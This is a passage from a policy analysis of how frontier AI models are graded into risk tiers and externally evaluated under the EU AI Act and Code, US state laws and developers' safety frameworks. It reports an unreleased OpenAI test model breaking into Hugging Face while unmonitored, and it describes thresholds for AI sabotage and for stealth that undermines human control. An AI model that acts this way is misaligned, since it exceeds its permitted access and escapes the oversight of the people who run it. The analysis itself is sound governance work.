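After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access under Measure 3.5, again with an exemption for similarly safe or safer models. The evaluators can test the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety restrictions. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure and a few other rules, the company may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their results. It normally cannot delay publication by more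 than 30 business days.

### One legal category, with tiers set by developers

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, the Act doesn't grade it any further. The developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations has the same four duties as the developer of one trained with 10²⁷. The finer grades come from the Code, under which each developer defines its own.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set measurable risk tiers, based on what models can do, for each of the four listed risks. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For biological risk, for example, a company could define its lowest tier as help with textbook questions, the next as useful advice to trained biologists, and the highest as guidance that would let a novice make a weapon. Another company could put everything between textbook help and guidance for novices into one tier. Equally dangerous models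 from the two companies could therefore be in different tiers.

Each company must explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each tier. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached, which gives it some time to prepare.

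These requirements are useful, but they connect the tiers mainly to safeguards. The Code says that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, yet Measure 4.1 and Appendix 3.5 don't say how much more external evaluators should do at each tier. A company could move a model from its lowest tier to its highest without having to give evaluators more time or access, which IEEE's levels would not allow.

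The Code provides for more assessment when a model changes. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training, wider user access, new tools or more run-time compute. These tests need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so they don't have to involve outsiders, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

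### Evaluations by the Commission

The Commission's power to evaluate models provides the deepest outside access in EU law. *Article 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

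*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

To judge the experts' independence, the regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work for developers under contract. Providers can object if they think an expert does not meet the criteria.

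Under Article 92, the Commission "may" evaluate a model, so a systemic-risk classification does not guarantee an evaluation. The Commission also needs enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A right to employee-level access is a strong reserve power, but tests that the Commission is free not to order cannot count as minimum tasks for evaluators.

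### High-risk systems, graded by use

The Act grades AI systems by their use, separately from models. Some high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and recruitment. Software that filters job applications could be high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or a simple statistical program.

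Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including those on training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. Before selling a system, they must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets those requirements. Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. In other cases, it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated to carry out assessments.

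Among the uses in Annex III, the amended Act provides for notified bodies only in biometrics (remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition). Providers of systems for the other uses rely on internal control. For regulated products containing AI, the existing product law determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body. Where that law lets manufacturers avoid one by following harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also follow harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's AI requirements.

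The Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for arranging any third-party assessment a high-risk system needs when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can take the work away if the body does it badly. Although the provider pays the notified body directly, the body has less reason to please the provider than an evaluator the provider appointed under the Code.

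None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The requirements will generally cover systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments also moved machinery into a group of products to which few of the Act's provisions apply directly.

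### Both schemes against the five properties

| Property of integrity levels | Systemic-risk models, under the Act and the Code | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Based on harm in a stated use | No, mainly on general ability and reach | Yes |
| Set early and revised | Yes, though a provider cannot reduce a model's training compute | Partly, since the intended use is known early but there are no finer grades to move between |
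| Fixes minimum tasks | Partly, because the Code requires outside tests but leaves their depth open | Yes |
| Independence rises with the level | Only on entering the category, and only through the Code | Only for some uses and products |
| Parts inherit levels under known rules | Partly | Partly |

High-risk systems are closer to integrity levels on the first property. Their providers know the intended use in advance, as the engineers who wrote Small Forces did, and can work out what a failure would do. Judging risk by intended use is less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider may intend it for harmless tasks such as writing emails while somebody else uses it to plan a cyberattack. The EU therefore has good reason to grade the model as well as the system.

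The use of notified bodies is harder to defend as a grading of harm. A provider of AI that helps run a power grid can assess its own system under internal control, while a provider of emotion-recognition software may need a notified body. Outside checks on biometric systems are reasonable because these systems can threaten people's rights. But a power grid failure could kill people, and IEEE's classical form of IV&V is meant for software with such consequences.

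Neither scheme has a complete rule for inheritance. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must supply the company with documentation, describe known limitations and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may make its system high-risk. For general-purpose models, the EU's one-third compute rule for modifications does not depend on whether a modification makes the model more dangerous.

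## What US state laws require at each tier

California, New York and Illinois sort frontier AI companies into two tiers by training compute and revenue. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, none of them requires outsiders to test a model. Illinois comes closest. From 2028, it requires an annual audit of whether companies in the higher tier have followed the law and their own safety policies.

California's *SB 53* came first, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. New York legislators later replaced much of their own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with text from SB 53. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

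### The two tiers and their duties

The lower tier consists of "frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines these as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company therefore enters the tier when it starts the training run. It moves up to "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

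Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

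| Duty under New York's amended law | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
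| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A small company could publish all of them without mentioning whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The state's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that concealed an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under the penalty section.

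### Disclosing outside evaluation without having to use it

Two of the duties on large developers mention outside evaluators. The safety framework must describe in detail how the company handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The report on each new model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York modelled these clauses on California's law, which also requires a description of the company's approach.

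On a plain reading, a company could comply by writing that it uses outside evaluators when it considers this useful, and then reporting that it used none. The law sets no minimum access or time for evaluators and has no rule on who may do the work.

The disclosure duty still partly binds a large developer, because the developer must comply with its own framework. If it commits in the framework to an outside biosecurity test before every release, skipping the test could lead to a fine. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under IEEE 1012, by contrast, a developer cannot remove a minimum task by rewriting its own plan.

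Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies see which companies have used outside evaluators. They may learn little else, because the law requires only summaries and allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

Both states had considered compulsory audits. According to Legal Dive, California's SB 1047 would have required one every year from 2026, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* describes strong opposition to it from Silicon Valley and some senior politicians in his party.

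Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting (summarised in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He was criticising the tier more than the audit. A safety engineer might well have agreed, since integrity levels depend on how people will use the software. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still grades companies by training compute but drops the audit.

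In the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 still included annual audits, due to start in 2030, but legislators later dropped them. After the amendments of 5 September, the bill's main duties on large developers were to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that state bills were moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

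New York's first draft of the RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. They kept a ban on releasing any model that its developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amended law dropped the ban and did not restore the audit requirement.

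The bill Hochul criticised no longer required an audit, but her point would have applied to the audit too, because an auditor can't do much with a vague requirement. Under the amended law, each company writes its own specific commitments into its framework, so there may be much more to check at one company than at another whose models are equally dangerous.

### What New York's regulator may add

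A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. It can make rules to implement the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples include providing information after a critical incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

The office could plausibly use this power to make disclosures about outside evaluation more informative, for example by requiring companies to state how long evaluators had, whether they could examine the model's weights and whether the company could veto their findings. Readers could then distinguish a week of black-box testing from a much deeper examination. But ordering companies to commission a deeper examination would go well beyond reporting, and the office would probably need a new law to do it. It can recommend changes to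 the Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### The annual audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that made Illinois the third state with safety rules for large AI developers and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere.

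Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two tiers as New York's law. Large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first enter the higher tier, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing capacity.

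The auditor must be able to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

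The audit checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and the reports based on them. If a company commits in its framework to a particular test, the auditor would check that the company ran it. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the test, try a better one or judge whether the framework is strict enough for the model. A company with a vague framework could therefore have an easier audit than one with detailed commitments, although every framework must cover the same ten topics.

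The Illinois audit is hard to place among the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. It resembles AAL-2 in that the auditor reads unredacted documents and assesses internal controls. But even an AAL-1 auditor tests a model directly, and the Illinois law mentions access to "materials" but not to models. An auditor might argue that model access is reasonably necessary to check some claims, and a company could dispute that.

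Under the law, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. However, the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year, so the auditor is not financially independent in IEEE's sense.

A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the tier, while fines in the EU can reach 3%. The maximum fine is also about what the cheapest AAL-2 audit costs.

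### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the organisations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

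The other bill, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

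Neither bill makes frontier developers hire an auditor. The bills could still help supply the accredited auditors that AAL-2 requires, and a state that later wanted to require audits could build on California's register.

Most other states were working on other AI issues. Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, with more than 100 bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

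### Federal access before release

The federal government sorts models by what they can do. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the order's framework, under which they give the government early access.

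The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the government has gone further in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

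A test of dangerous abilities resembles an integrity level more closely than a count of training operations does. But the test is secret, and the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public therefore can't tell whether officials examine more dangerous models in more depth or only for longer.

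Congress has three main proposals, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, and would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required independent audits of large frontier developers (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, but Transformer reports that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

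The other two are rival proposals that would give the government a more direct role in overseeing models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Either would allow much deeper checking than the Illinois audit, but neither would by itself make evaluation deeper for more dangerous models.

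### What moving up a tier changes

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in 2028. Its revenue is $400 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. In 2028 it is an ordinary frontier developer in all three states, so it must publish basic facts about the model and report any critical incidents. In 2029 it becomes a large frontier developer, although the model hasn't changed. California and New York then require it to publish a safety framework and, for its next model, summaries of its risk assessments. Illinois also requires it to hire an auditor.

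The higher tier mostly adds disclosure requirements, and one state also requires a check that the company has done what it disclosed. A company that discovered its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would stay in the lower tier if its revenue was too small. The states leave grading by danger to the large developers, whose frameworks must explain the capability thresholds they use, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

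## What developers' capability tiers require

Large AI developers wrote capability thresholds into their safety policies before American states required them to explain any. A threshold describes a dangerous capability that a model might have, so it is closer to the harm-based grading of integrity levels than a count of training operations is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all attach safeguards to their thresholds, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection for a model's weights, but they attach much less external assessment.

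### Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic has changed what its grades measure. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), "AI Safety Level" (ASL) could mean a grade of model or a package of safeguards. In October 2024, the company restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds, so that it could strengthen protection against a particular danger without moving the whole model up a grade. In March 2025, it added that these thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model may be excellent at chemistry and poor at sabotage. IEEE gives an uneven system the highest level of any of its parts, which is simpler but can mean extra work on parts that could do little harm.

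Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now uses the levels only for safeguards that are already in place. The company found that listing the controls needed for future models was "overly rigid", and it prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

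- Known chemical and biological weapons: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- New chemical and biological weapons: a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access and skill at deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
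- Automated research and development (R&D): the model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

The automated R&D threshold matters most for external assessment, and Anthropic admits that it has been difficult to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if more computing power and better training methods normally make AI development nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

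In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI tools that only offset a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to threefold a year without the tools but stayed at ninefold with them, the pace would not have doubled. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold in this way.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For new chemical and biological weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while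 others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if one of its models is past the automated R&D threshold, it has a clear lead over its competitors, and it has no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic also judges its own progress on some of the planned safeguards. One goal was an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders its bug bounty programme rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. An external assessor could check whether the comparison was fair.

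Anthropic's staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

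### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if it has concluded that a model covered by the report is past the automated R&D threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if it leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

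The rule sets fairly strict conditions on who may do the review. Reviewers need experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They should not belong to a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, whereas the EU Code and the Illinois law let the company choose by itself.

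Reviewers see the report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views on its evidence, reasoning and redactions within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic. This would largely address METR's objection to the general veto that Anthropic held over its 2026 review.

But the rule doesn't guarantee reviewers access to the model, which even an AAL-1 auditor would have. Anthropic can also send reviewers the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the trust, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. The company says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

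Making the review depend on redactions has some logic. If Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any expert can examine its argument. The company can also avoid a compulsory review by publishing more. But nobody has to read a public report, and its readers can't make Anthropic answer their questions.

Limiting the compulsory review to automated R&D is harder to defend. A model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon needs no external review unless the trust asks for one. Anthropic also judges whether a model is past the R&D threshold, so it decides whether outsiders have to check that judgement. METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report and found the evidence on automated R&D inadequate, but the current rule would not have required that review, because Anthropic had placed the model below its threshold. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the AI research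 threshold it then used required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic is starting with a narrow rule and treating the practice as an experiment because this kind of review has no well-established organisations or procedures. In the long run it favours much more outside control. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

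Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, regardless of which thresholds its models have crossed. It covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some others. A procedural reviewer could easily spot the delay, but might have to study the tests themselves to notice the missing techniques.

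### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

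The previous version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because it did not use them in its safety work. An integrity level would be useless for the same reason if no tasks were assigned to it.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results along with other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

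A High model needs safeguards before release, though the requirements differ somewhat between fields. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has.

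OpenAI's capability levels do not prescribe any external assessment tasks. OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside evaluation, and says it "may" seek outside tests of safeguards, particularly for models past a High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask independent experts for an opinion, but does not have to. Reaching High therefore makes an outside test more likely, but neither High nor Critical requires one.

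### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

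*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. An external assessor could have checked whether this was the halt the framework requires and whether the new safeguards were good enough for training to resume. The framework let OpenAI decide whether to involve one.

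The breach in the title was a separate incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with Boeing's grading of MCAS, a low estimate of the danger had led to less scrutiny. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing.

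### OpenAI's newer arrangements

OpenAI has also begun to organise its precautions by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Once staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. On release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale.

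These stages are useful because a model can do harm before the public can use it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But they are not another set of risk tiers, because a model's stage depends on how close it is to release, not on how dangerous it is.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an outside assessor could examine. The company called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

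On 16 November, OpenAI announced its deepest arrangement with outsiders in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilot is more recent than the company's published thresholds. In it, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The staff discussions and cooling-off periods resemble those of an AAL-2 audit. However, the Preparedness Framework does not require such assessments at either High or Critical, and OpenAI can end the pilot.

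OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely match High and Critical. The framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, though the EU Code requires signatories to set them. Under the framework, OpenAI "may solicit" outside help, including tests of safeguards when a model approaches a new tier.

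OpenAI also uses the document as its public summary for the EU Code. The summary's "may" doesn't remove the Code's duty to use outside evaluators, but someone who read only the summary would not learn when that duty applies.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, is based on Critical Capability Levels. Google sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Three of the levels concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other two concern AI that accelerates or automates AI research.

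Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. One covers help with CBRN weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further precautions, Google could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if new abilities could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It also sets an alert threshold for each critical level to get a warning if a model might reach that level before the next assessment.

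Google recommends a security level for each critical level, using a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. For cyberattacks, it recommends level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4. Google can accept weaker security if that security matches the protection on other models with similar abilities, or if Google decides the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

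At a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after it has added safeguards. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case. Google's own assessment therefore becomes more demanding as the danger rises, much as it would under IEEE 1012. Google has no similar rule for external assessment. It involves outside parties "where required or appropriate" and consults experts on models near a threshold "as needed".

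An "appropriate governance function" inside the company makes the final decision on release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, "with limited external accountability". It still considers the update an improvement, especially the tracked levels and the stricter security standard.

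Google does more external testing than its framework requires. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external safety testing and another on external testing for CBRN risks. These tests may be thorough, but the framework would not prevent Google from doing less external testing on a more dangerous model.

### What each threshold triggers

The three companies define similar dangers differently. If AI tripled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would probably consider its automated R&D threshold crossed. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or roughly five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months. Google's level for accelerated research requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. A law that required a deep external assessment at each company's highest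 tier could therefore apply to one company and not to another in the same position.

All three policies also take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI, for example, can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. There is a reasonable case for this, since restricting one model does little good when people can easily get the same help from another. But engineers would not lower the integrity level of an aircraft's flight software because a rival manufacturer had tested its own less thoroughly. None of the policies requires an outsider to confirm that the rival model is as dangerous.

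The table below covers 17 thresholds and lists only the duties that each company's policy attaches to them. External assessment is discretionary for 16 of them, although the last column has an entry for every threshold. The exception is Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D, where external assessment is required only if the trust asks for it or the risk report is significantly redacted.

| Developer | Threshold | Safeguard duty | External assessment duty |
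|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Review only if the trust asks |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Review only if the trust asks |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Review only if the trust asks |
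| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Pursue stronger security, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments and better red-teaming | Review if the report is significantly redacted or the trust asks |
| OpenAI | High: biology and chemistry | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before release | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI | High: cybersecurity | As above, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | At OpenAI's discretion |
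| OpenAI | High: AI self-improvement | Security controls | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI | Critical: all three fields | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked: CBRN weapons | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release | At Google's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if needed | At Google's discretion |
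| Google DeepMind | Critical: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Safeguards and a safety case before release; security level 2+ recommended | At Google's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Critical: accelerated AI research | Safeguards and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended | At Google's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Critical: automated AI research | As above, with security level 4 recommended | At Google's discretion |

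## Setting a tier before capabilities are known

If a model's tier determines how thoroughly outsiders examine it, somebody has to choose the tier first. The right choice depends on what the model can do, and a thorough examination may be the only way to find that out. A regulator who starts with a low tier orders a light assessment, which finds little and so seems to confirm the low tier. Similarly, the 737 MAX's flight-control function did not get a closer look because it had been rated "major".

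Software engineers can mostly avoid this circular problem because they decide what a program is for before they write it. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses its size, data and training method, then finds out what the model can do after training it.

Anthropic faced this problem when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Biologists can put the Ebola virus in the highest level because they have studied it, but Anthropic's higher levels had to cover "systems that have never been built before". The company therefore promised only that it would define each level before training any model at the level below.

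The circularity would do little harm if developers could predict a model's abilities or if a quick test could reveal them. Both are possible to some extent.

### How well developers can predict abilities

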